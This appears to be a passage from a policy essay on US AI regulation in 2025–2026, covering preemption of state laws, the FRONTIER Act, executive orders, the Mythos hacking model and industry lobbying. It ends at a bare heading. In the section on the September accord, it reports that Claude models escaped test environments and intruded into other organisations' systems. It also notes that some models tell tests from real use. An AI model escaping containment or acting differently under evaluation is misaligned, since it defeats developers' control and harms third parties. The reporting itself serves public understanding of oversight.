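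Colorado would probably have weakened its AI act in some form without xAI's lawsuit or the federal government's support for it. Polis had doubts about the act when he signed it in 2024. Legislators postponed it in August 2025, before Trump issued his order, and were already trying to amend it again when xAI sued. Proskauer's lawyers read the suit as a sign that companies feared the amendments would not pass in time. The suit and the federal support probably hurried legislators, and may have persuaded them to remove more than they otherwise would have.

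In Connecticut, the industry made the same arguments and lost. CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing on 4 March 2026. After the bill passed, the group asked Governor Ned Lamont on 7 May to veto it, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast. Lamont signed it, although his opposition had helped to stop even broader bills in 2024 and 2025.

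Levy describes the same sequence across the country. Governors vetoed or derailed the most ambitious state bills because they thought these would burden the industry too much, and legislators then proposed narrower ones. Companies have had more success in shaping state AI laws than in removing states' power to pass them.

### The White House framework

In Order 14365, Trump had also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave alone state rules on subjects such as child safety and the government's own purchases. They published their recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026 in a framework that had no legal force. Matt Schruers, the president of CCIA, responded that the framework showed how urgent it was to advance American leadership in AI, and that an overly restrictive approach not matched to risk might invite legal challenges. EPIC called the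 framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

Blackburn produced her own draft that month, the Trump America AI Act, which would also override at least some state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. She had done more than any other senator to kill the moratorium, but she evidently did not object to preemption in principle. In 2025 she had refused to give up state protections for children and artists before Congress passed federal ones.

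### The June draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It was the first bipartisan proposal to combine preemption with serious duties on frontier developers. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use the models.

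In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defined those risks in almost the same way as New York's RAISE Act. Violations could have cost developers up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also protected whistleblowers. Independent companies would have audited developers under a system run by CAISI, the federal testing body, as the Institute for Law & AI explains.

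Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois legislature had passed its law only weeks earlier. State attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal version. But Roll Call found no difference in the text between federalising a state law and preempting it. The draft would also have displaced a California law that is not a safety rule and requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

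The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum for state laws into a maximum. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group he leads, had already begun advertising in Trahan's home state to pressure her. On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), so opposition still came from both parties, as it had in 2025.

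The June draft was a bipartisan compromise, but it still had opponents on every side. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes objections from some companies as well as from unions and civil society groups. The White House was sceptical of anything that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Jung, of the technology policy group TechFreedom, argued that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved.

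### The FRONTIER Act and its threshold

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the parts on frontier models and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

The preemption clause was much narrower. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still apply general laws to AI, regulate the companies and people who use it, protect children and set conditions for their own AI purchases.

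This won over several people who had criticised the June draft. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, supported the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Trahan's office did not quote CCIA.

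The industry had persuaded lawmakers that a patchwork of state AI laws was a problem, but it had not gotten the policy it wanted as the solution. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, sponsors from both parties promised a single national standard in place of 50 state ones. That standard would consist of new duties for the industry's largest companies.

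The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden used in 2023. The threshold may already be too high. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took less computing than that to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Anthropic would probably still fall under the bill, because "most" leaves room for at least one larger model. But another company that trained its models as efficiently could build one of the best in the world without reaching the threshold.

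The California and New York laws share this weakness, while Anthropic's own proposal for federal rules uses a threshold ten times lower.

A high threshold would matter more once Congress had limited the states. The preemption clause refers to "artificial intelligence developers", which on its own does not exclude developers below the threshold. If courts read the clause broadly, a company with an efficient but dangerous model could avoid both the federal duties and any new state ones. The sponsors could prevent this by limiting the clause to developers that the federal duties cover.

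### The switch to a floor

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that changes the clause to floor preemption, under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, so it was unclear who would decide whether a state law counted as more protective.

Trahan made the change 16 days after the midterms, in which Democrats won the House. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic majority would prefer its own AI framework to her deal with Obernolte, and a floor makes the bill easier to defend within her party. The advertising against her in Massachusetts and the letter from state legislators may also have influenced her, but they are less likely than the election to have caused the final step, because both came months earlier and she still introduced a bill in July that set a ceiling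 in three areas.

For the companies, a federal floor would defeat most of the purpose of a national law, because they would take on federal duties and still have to follow any stricter state rules. Trade groups that spent 2025 asking for a single set of rules might reasonably prefer no bill at all.

### Success by order and delay, failure by vote

The two main attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws were the moratorium and the Obernolte-Trahan bill. Between 2025 and 2026, each new version of these proposals left the states with more power than the one before. Obernolte and Trahan also wanted developers to accept federal duties in exchange for the limits on state laws.

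| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Almost all AI-specific laws, for ten years | None |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Most AI-specific laws in states that took the money, for five years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on the development of models, for three years | Safety plans, audits and whistleblower protection |
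| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal act | Similar to the FRONTIER Act |

The companies that supported the 2025 moratorium asked for a great deal without offering anything in return. If they had offered earlier to accept duties under federal law, they might have won stronger preemption than they can get now, although Republicans were less interested in such duties in 2025.

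The industry's clearest success was Executive Order 14365, which needed only Trump's agreement, and he had already made deregulation of AI his policy in his first week in office. Lobbying may have affected the timing and the legal arguments, but the order is poor evidence that money can change an unwilling politician's mind. The order has also achieved less than its critics feared. The administration has missed its own deadlines, and it has challenged only one law in court, which the state was already moving to drop.

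The industry did much worse when legislators had to vote on the question by itself. That fits the theory of quiet politics, since the moratorium passed the House while few people were paying attention and failed in the Senate after governors, parents' groups and musicians had drawn public attention to it. But the Senate vote is the only clear example, because the House voted on a whole budget and the defence bill never produced a vote on preemption.

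Delay in Congress has been more reliable for the industry than seeking a ban. By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved 11 AI bills since the start of the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported later that month that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act by early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. As Londono points out, any stricter successor would have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

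This deadlock is so far a victory for companies that wanted to avoid federal duties, but not for those that wanted a single national rulebook. Those companies have to comply with California's frontier law now and New York's from 1 January 2027, and nothing in federal law prevents other states from adding their own.

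## Did new evidence about risk move policy?

Governments sometimes loosen rules because a danger turns out to be smaller than they feared, in which case lobbying explains little of the change. The main scientific assessments of AI reported growing risks, although by early 2025 there was a respectable case that the danger was smaller than feared. The Trump administration did not dispute those assessments when it explained why it was cutting rules. In 2026, after AI models had become much better at hacking, the administration moved back towards oversight within about two months. New evidence therefore explains the partial return of oversight better than it explains the retreat.

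### The case that the retreat was reasonable

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers trained more powerful models anyway, and by January 2025 none of those models had caused a catastrophe.

Early tests of the most specific fear, biological weapons, were also fairly reassuring. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, which had helped draft Biden's order. Teams planned attacks, some using only the internet and others using a language model as well. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran its own trial with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates.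 Access to GPT-4 improved their answers slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Both studies were small enough to miss a modest effect, but neither supported the more alarming claims of 2023.

The computing threshold in Biden's order also proved a poor measure of danger, because one of the strongest models in the world fell well below it. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so that model took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of Biden's threshold. The additional training that turned it into R1 added comparatively little.

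Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest argument against controls on development in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools much more slowly than developers invent them. They argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes would do the most harm, so society has time to notice problems and respond.

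Narayanan and Kapoor also think that developers are badly placed to prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing, but an email filter can check the sender and the link. They argue that restricting powerful models to a few organisations would become harder as costs fell, would concentrate power, and would leave society exposed if a dangerous model spread anyway. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences that limit harm regardless of who has the technology.

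These arguments justify a smaller retreat than the one that happened. Biden set his reporting threshold at about five times the computing that outside researchers estimate GPT-4's training took, so the duty was meant for later models. GPT-4's harmlessness is weak evidence about those. The Commerce Department could have rewritten the threshold without ending the duty. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing, but they support requiring developers to disclose information, because governments need evidence to respond well. Someone who agreed with them in January 2025 would have kept a reporting duty and changed which models it covered. Their essay came out three months after Trump revoked the order, although they had been making related arguments for years.

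### What scientists were reporting

The broadest assessment of the evidence was the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, led the 96 experts who wrote the first full edition. It came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump revoked Biden's order.

Bengio and colleagues reported that some dangers were growing. A leading developer had recently raised its biological risk rating for its newest model from low to medium. AI systems could carry out simple and moderately difficult hacking tasks. Experts agreed that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but disagreed widely about whether that would change over the next several years. Bengio and colleagues wrote that policymakers therefore faced an "evidence dilemma". Early rules might prove unnecessary,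 but waiting for proof might leave policymakers unprepared for a sudden jump in ability.

The second edition, published in February 2026, was more worrying. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In one competition, AI systems found 77% of the flaws organisers had planted in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks. Some models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable.

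Assessed risk therefore rose between the two editions, most clearly for hacking and biological weapons. Evidence of serious harm grew more slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that a laboratory test of what a model can do doesn't show what attackers will achieve with it. But nobody could reasonably have read either edition as a reason to relax. The United States backed the first edition but withheld its support from the second, according to TIME's *U.S. Withholds Support From Global AI Safety Report* (2026).

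### The reasons officials gave

If officials had cut rules because they thought the danger had shrunk, they would probably have said so, since that would have been a good answer to critics. The table counts the reasons given in the passages that justify each policy: the sentences on purpose and policy in the two orders, the four main points Vance announced in his speech, and the introduction to the AI Action Plan's section on removing regulation. One passage can count in both columns.

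| Text | Passages counted | Leadership, innovation or growth | A danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14179, January 2025 | 5 sentences | 5 | 0 |
| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | 4 points | 3 | 0 |
| AI Action Plan on regulation, July 2025 | 4 sentences | 3 | 0 |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | 6 sentences | 4 | 1 |

The last column does not include Vance's remaining point, which was about ideological bias and censorship. None of these passages refers to a study, a test or an incident, or contains an argument that AI had turned out safer than expected. Vance did question the motives of large companies that ask for safety rules, but that is a reason to distrust the companies, not evidence about AI's risks.

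Presidents seldom cite research in their orders, so the absence of studies from an order is weaker evidence than it looks. Biden's order also asserted dangers without citing any studies. Even the June 2026 order, which followed a jump in one model's abilities, mentions only "new national security considerations" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

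About seven of the Action Plan's 30 groups of recommendations deal with AI's dangers or failures, including biosecurity, faked evidence in court and the response to AI incidents. Trump's advisers wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and weapons development. They accepted much of what the scientists were reporting but still wanted fewer duties on developers, because they thought the United States had to lead in AI.

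### Mythos and the cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was unclear how much the model improved on finding them in practice.

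The administration reacted quickly. On 30 April it blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker. For several weeks people in Washington discussed an "FDA for AI", a body that would approve models before release as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. By 20 May the White House had settled on a much weaker draft executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. Cameron reports that Mythos partly inspired the draft.

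Trump cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand, after David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser, phoned him to object. The next morning Trump explained that the order "gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China", according to Jones Walker. Mentat's *Killed by three phone calls*, an unsigned online summary, reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called, and that Sacks feared a voluntary review might one day become compulsory. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that the order would have affected, but an anonymous account is weak evidence that they called.

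In an article published five days after the cancellation, Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the draft already stated that it created no compulsory powers, yet it "couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". Their account may not be neutral, because Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* lists Rozenshtein as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, and Anthropic was one of the companies invited to the ceremony.

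OpenAI and Anthropic reported record lobbying in the same quarter, but the best-documented intervention was a phone call. A chief executive's call would add little to a company's reported lobbying total, and Sacks's call would not count as lobbying if nobody paid him to make it. He had influence because Trump knew and trusted him, and that influence is hard to attribute to anyone's spending.

### What changed before the June order

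Trump signed the order in private on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. It was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in the draft, and adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

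The cut from 90 days to 30 moved the order about four-fifths of the way to the 14 days that some people in the industry had wanted. That is a clear concession, but its practical effect is smaller because developers can refuse to take part whatever the limit is. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, called the change a "minor win for the tech industry". He thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight, since Trump signed almost the same document. BGR's clients have included Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia, so Cooksey was not hostile to the industry.

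Under the order, several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

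Many news reports described this as 30 days before public release. Just Security points out that the order gives the government access before the trusted partners, who might then have the model to themselves for an indefinite period. If companies agree to take part, officials could gain lasting influence over who gets the most capable models.

Another clause states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) considers this the most important part of the order because it ended the idea of an FDA for AI, but it also notes that a compulsory system would need classified tests and a procedure for sharing models too. On the same point, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*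 warns against turning voluntary cooperation into "an unofficial system of AI governance".

Companies that stay out of the voluntary review may also lose sales. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that AI developers sell to federal agencies, defence contractors, banks and hospitals, and that these customers may prefer models the government has tested. The government still can't veto a release, and developers don't have to wait for officials to finish testing.

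Much of the order focuses on resilience more than on controlling AI development. It directs agencies to strengthen their own computer systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. It also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry find software flaws and distribute fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued for this kind of defence, so someone who accepted both their argument and the evidence from Mythos could support most of what Trump signed.

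The White House did not present the order as a change of direction. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it listed the order after a series of deregulatory achievements, beginning with the end of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) was more direct about the reason for the order, explaining that models can find unknown flaws on their own, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help.

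### The secret framework and the stalled draft

The agencies had until 1 August, 60 days in all, to design the voluntary system. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was finished and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration has not published the framework.

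The order required the tests for hacking ability to be classified, and there are good reasons to keep those from attackers. It did not require secrecy for the rest of the framework, such as how companies apply or what officials may do with a model. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't compare it with the order or find out whether companies obtained further concessions. On a personal blog, Goryachev lists Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants and says he believes they gained a say in setting the threshold for covered models. The order did promise to protect participants' intellectual property, but the claim about the threshold needs stronger evidence than a blog post.

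The administration also drafted an order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies that build the most advanced models. Officials circulated it internally for some weeks before it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Google's public proposal for a similar body may have influenced the draft, but officials could also have copied the body that oversees stockbrokers. The stall counts against the view that Washington simply gives AI companies what they ask for. It fits better with a divided industry, since Meta opposes review before release and Sacks objected even to the voluntary order.

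### The September accord

By September the evidence included real intrusions as well as test scores. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). These failures by leading developers to control their own models during testing made it harder to argue that the danger was speculative.

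Some of the companies' leaders were now asking for regulation, but their warnings were "slamming into political intransigence in Washington", according to an Associated Press article published by PBS News (*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Trump still opposed new rules and Congress had no consensus (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would have given developers a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Two weeks later the bipartisan talks had stalled, and senators might not even manage to introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

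On 29 September Trump hosted the companies' leaders at the White House and signed an executive order that only replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. The safety commitments were in a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Greg Brockman, one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, signed for OpenAI. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, an article for the technology news site Nextgov.

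The accord calls for developers to have four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and should prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the board should then receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

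The accord's commitments are not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and when reporters asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." According to the text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

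A compulsory alternative failed in the Senate on the same day. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. The bill would have created a safety board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

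Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety, and he did not claim that the evidence was weak. He objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and described AI as a race with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson pointed to the companies' own "statement of principles" when he declined to promise legislation. The accord therefore gave opponents of a law an alternative to offer, whether or not the companies intended that.

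Republicans did not all agree. Josh Hawley called that day for mandatory testing before release, citing national security. Thom Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium on state AI laws, wanted to ask companies which self-imposed rules they could accept. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies approaching record stock market listings would put safety ahead of their share price.

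The table sets out what is known about the industry's part in each step.

| Step in 2026 | Industry's known part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Draft order, 21 May | Sacks phoned Trump; some companies' officials wanted a shorter review | Trump cancelled the signing |
| Order 14409, 2 June | The same | Limit on government access cut from 90 days to 30 |
| Voluntary framework, 3 August | Companies discussed it at the White House | Text unpublished |
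| Draft order for a self-regulatory body | Google had proposed something similar | Stalled |
| Accord, 29 September | Six companies signed it | No legal force |

### Evidence, industry or the security agencies

One reading is that the administration changed direction because of new evidence, and the industry kept the new policy voluntary. The timing supports the part about evidence, because the administration had spent 15 months removing duties from developers and changed course within weeks of Mythos, with no election in between. The scope of the June order supports it too, because the order covers only hacking, the danger that Mythos had demonstrated. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, although Biden's definition would have included it.

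It is harder to show that the industry kept the policy voluntary. The draft order had no compulsory powers even before Sacks phoned, so his call can't be the reason. Companies may have lobbied against an FDA for AI in the weeks before, but Trump had opposed binding rules since his first week in office and might have rejected the idea without their lobbying. In September several developers were asking for regulation and still got a voluntary accord. At most, the public record supports the claim that people close to the industry delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the government's access by up to 60 days. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reasonably counts this susceptibility to outside interests as a reason to distrust the administration's oversight, but it doesn't show that those interests designed the policy.

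The other reading is that the security agencies acted for reasons of their own. Besides protecting American networks, the NSA breaks into foreign ones, so early access to the best hacking models is useful to it whether or not the public is in danger. The order lets the NSA's director decide which models qualify and gives the government a say in who else gets them. Tech Policy Press described a system that was already forming in May without a signed order, in which intelligence agencies led the evaluations and the civilian regulator played little part. The secrecy of the August framework also fits this reading better than it fits an effort to inform the public.

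The two readings overlap because the hacking ability that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful to the NSA. The evidence from Mythos probably persuaded officials that they had to act, and the agencies' interests then shaped what they did. But defending hospitals and banks was also part of the order, so those interests do not explain all of it.

The escapes of models from their developers' test environments in September are a partial test. They mainly showed that the developers had weak control over their models. This was at least as good a reason for oversight as Mythos had been, but the remedy would have been to impose duties on companies, and the security agencies stood to gain less from that. The administration responded with an accord that gives no government agency a role in checking whether the companies keep their promises.

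## Would a new government and competition with China have produced the retreat anyway?

Trump would probably have revoked Biden's AI order even if no AI company had lobbied against it. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Soon afterwards Trump signalled on the campaign trail that he would revoke it, according to Fortune (2024), and he did so on his first day back in office. The election is a weaker explanation for later steps, such as the order against state AI laws, because Republicans were divided over them.

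### A promise older than the lobbying

The Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal Biden's AI order in its platform of 8 July 2024. It called the order "dangerous" and objected to "Radical Leftwing ideas" as well as lost innovation. The party also promised to cut regulation across the economy, lift restrictions on energy production, cancel Biden's electric vehicle rules and end a "crackdown" on cryptocurrency.

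Trump also acted on his general promise to cut regulation. In Executive Order 14192, which he signed on 31 January 2025, he told agencies to find ten existing rules to repeal for every new one they proposed. AI was one of many industries that gained, because he wanted less regulation of nearly everything.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 Oct 2023 | Biden signs Order 14110, and Trump soon signals that he will end it |
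| June 2024 | The investor David Sacks hosts a fundraiser for Trump |
| 8 July 2024 | Republicans promise the repeal in their platform |
| Mid-July 2024 | Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorse Trump |
| Dec 2024 | Trump chooses Sacks and two other people from the industry as AI and science advisers |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 |
| Aug 2025 | Leading the Future launches |

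The repeal came seven months before Leading the Future existed, so the group can't have caused it. OpenAI and Anthropic probably didn't cause it either. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and by then neither company had spent $1 million in a single quarter. Anthropic also generally wanted more regulation.

The older technology companies already had large lobbying budgets, so the timing does not rule out their influence on Trump's promise. But lobbying reports would not show whether they had any. Companies report their contacts with officials, and Trump held no office until January 2025, so they did not have to disclose discussions about AI with his campaign. The case for industry influence before the repeal therefore depends on campaign money and personal connections.

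### Campaign and inauguration money

Musk, who runs xAI, spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, according to Wright and Leeds-Matthews's *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, and Andreessen gave another $844,600 to Trump's campaign and the Republican Party, according to Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley’s Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024). Their combined $5.8 million was about 2% of what Musk spent.

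This money came too late to produce the promise. All three men endorsed Trump after the platform was released. Sacks's June fundraiser came before the platform, but months after Trump first talked about ending the order. At most, early donors helped turn something Trump had said in his campaign into official party policy.

The money could still have caused the repeal by helping Trump win. If Musk's spending raised Trump's chance of winning from 48% to 52% (invented figures), and Kamala Harris would have kept the order, the spending would account for 4 of the 52 points, or about 8% of the repeal. The real effect could be smaller. Musk's super PAC spent much of its money on mail, canvassing and phone calls (Good Morning America, 2024). Kalla and Broockman's work suggests that these methods change few votes in general elections, although they might raise turnout.

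It is also doubtful that Musk was paying for weaker safety rules. In August 2024 he publicly backed SB 1047, California's failed AI safety bill. His main complaint about AI policy was about "woke AI", his term for systems with a liberal bias. Fortune (2025) noted that Trump's replacement for Biden's AI order was in line with that complaint.

Andreessen and Horowitz had a clearer commercial motive. They said Trump's policies were the best for cryptocurrency and startups, and Horowitz said on the firm's podcast that "the future of our business" was at stake, along with the future of technology and of America (Fortune (2024)). In October, Horowitz also announced a "significant" donation to Harris without endorsing her policies. He may have wanted good relations with whoever won.

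The companies gave mostly after the election. Schouten, Wright and Leeds Matthews report in *Donald Trump raised nearly $240 million for his inauguration* that Trump's inaugural committee raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Sam Altman. Google and Microsoft also gave $1 million each, which was more than three times Google's usual gift and twice Microsoft's, according to GZERO Media. These six donations made up 2.5% of the total, and one poultry company gave almost as much.

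Trump's plans for Biden's order were already well known by then, so the donors were probably seeking goodwill for later decisions. They had no guarantee of getting it, and within three months of the inauguration, Nvidia faced new restrictions on its chip sales to China.

In 2025, after the inauguration donations, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave Trump's political committee $25 million, much more than any of those donations and separate from what they gave Leading the Future. The gift came too late to affect the repeal, but it could have helped the industry with the decisions Trump made towards the end of that year.

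### People from the industry in the White House

Appointments are a more plausible route for industry influence than donations, because the people Trump appointed wrote much of his AI policy.

Sacks became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency after being one of Trump's most prominent Silicon Valley fundraisers (Fortune, 2024). He and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold about $200 million of crypto-related assets, and he gave up holdings in AI companies such as xAI and Meta (Axios, 2025). But he and the firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

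Federal law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House gave Sacks waivers. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. Sacks replied that the government's ethics office had approved them and that the job had cost him a lot of money. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025) reports that after the New York Times investigated his investments, his lawyers accused it of ignoring the ethics guidance he had received.

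Sacks was a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of work. In September 2025 Democrats in Congress asked whether he had already exceeded that limit (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation*, 2025). He left the post in March 2026, saying he had used up his days (Newser, *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up*, 2026).

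Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz until November 2024, and Sacks recruited him as a senior White House adviser on AI. He helped draft the AI Action Plan, the order against state AI laws and the March 2026 framework for Congress, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a watchdog group hostile to such appointments. Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for months for action against state laws, so about a year after leaving the firm, Krishnan was helping to write a policy it wanted. His role makes it more likely that the firm's legal argument about interstate commerce reached the order directly, but it doesn't prove that he passed the argument on.

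Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, was a managing director at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, from March 2021 to January 2025 (ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*). He had already been chief technology officer in Trump's first term (Axios, 2024), so Trump could have chosen him again without the AI industry's recommendation.

Sacks and Kratsios also chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Andreessen. Of the first 13 members Trump announced in March 2026, only one was a university scientist. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, reports that eight of the 15 members in his first term were university scientists and two were chief executives. Trump was president both times, so a change of party can't explain why industry leaders had so much more access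 in his second term.

### Commercial influence or shared ideology?

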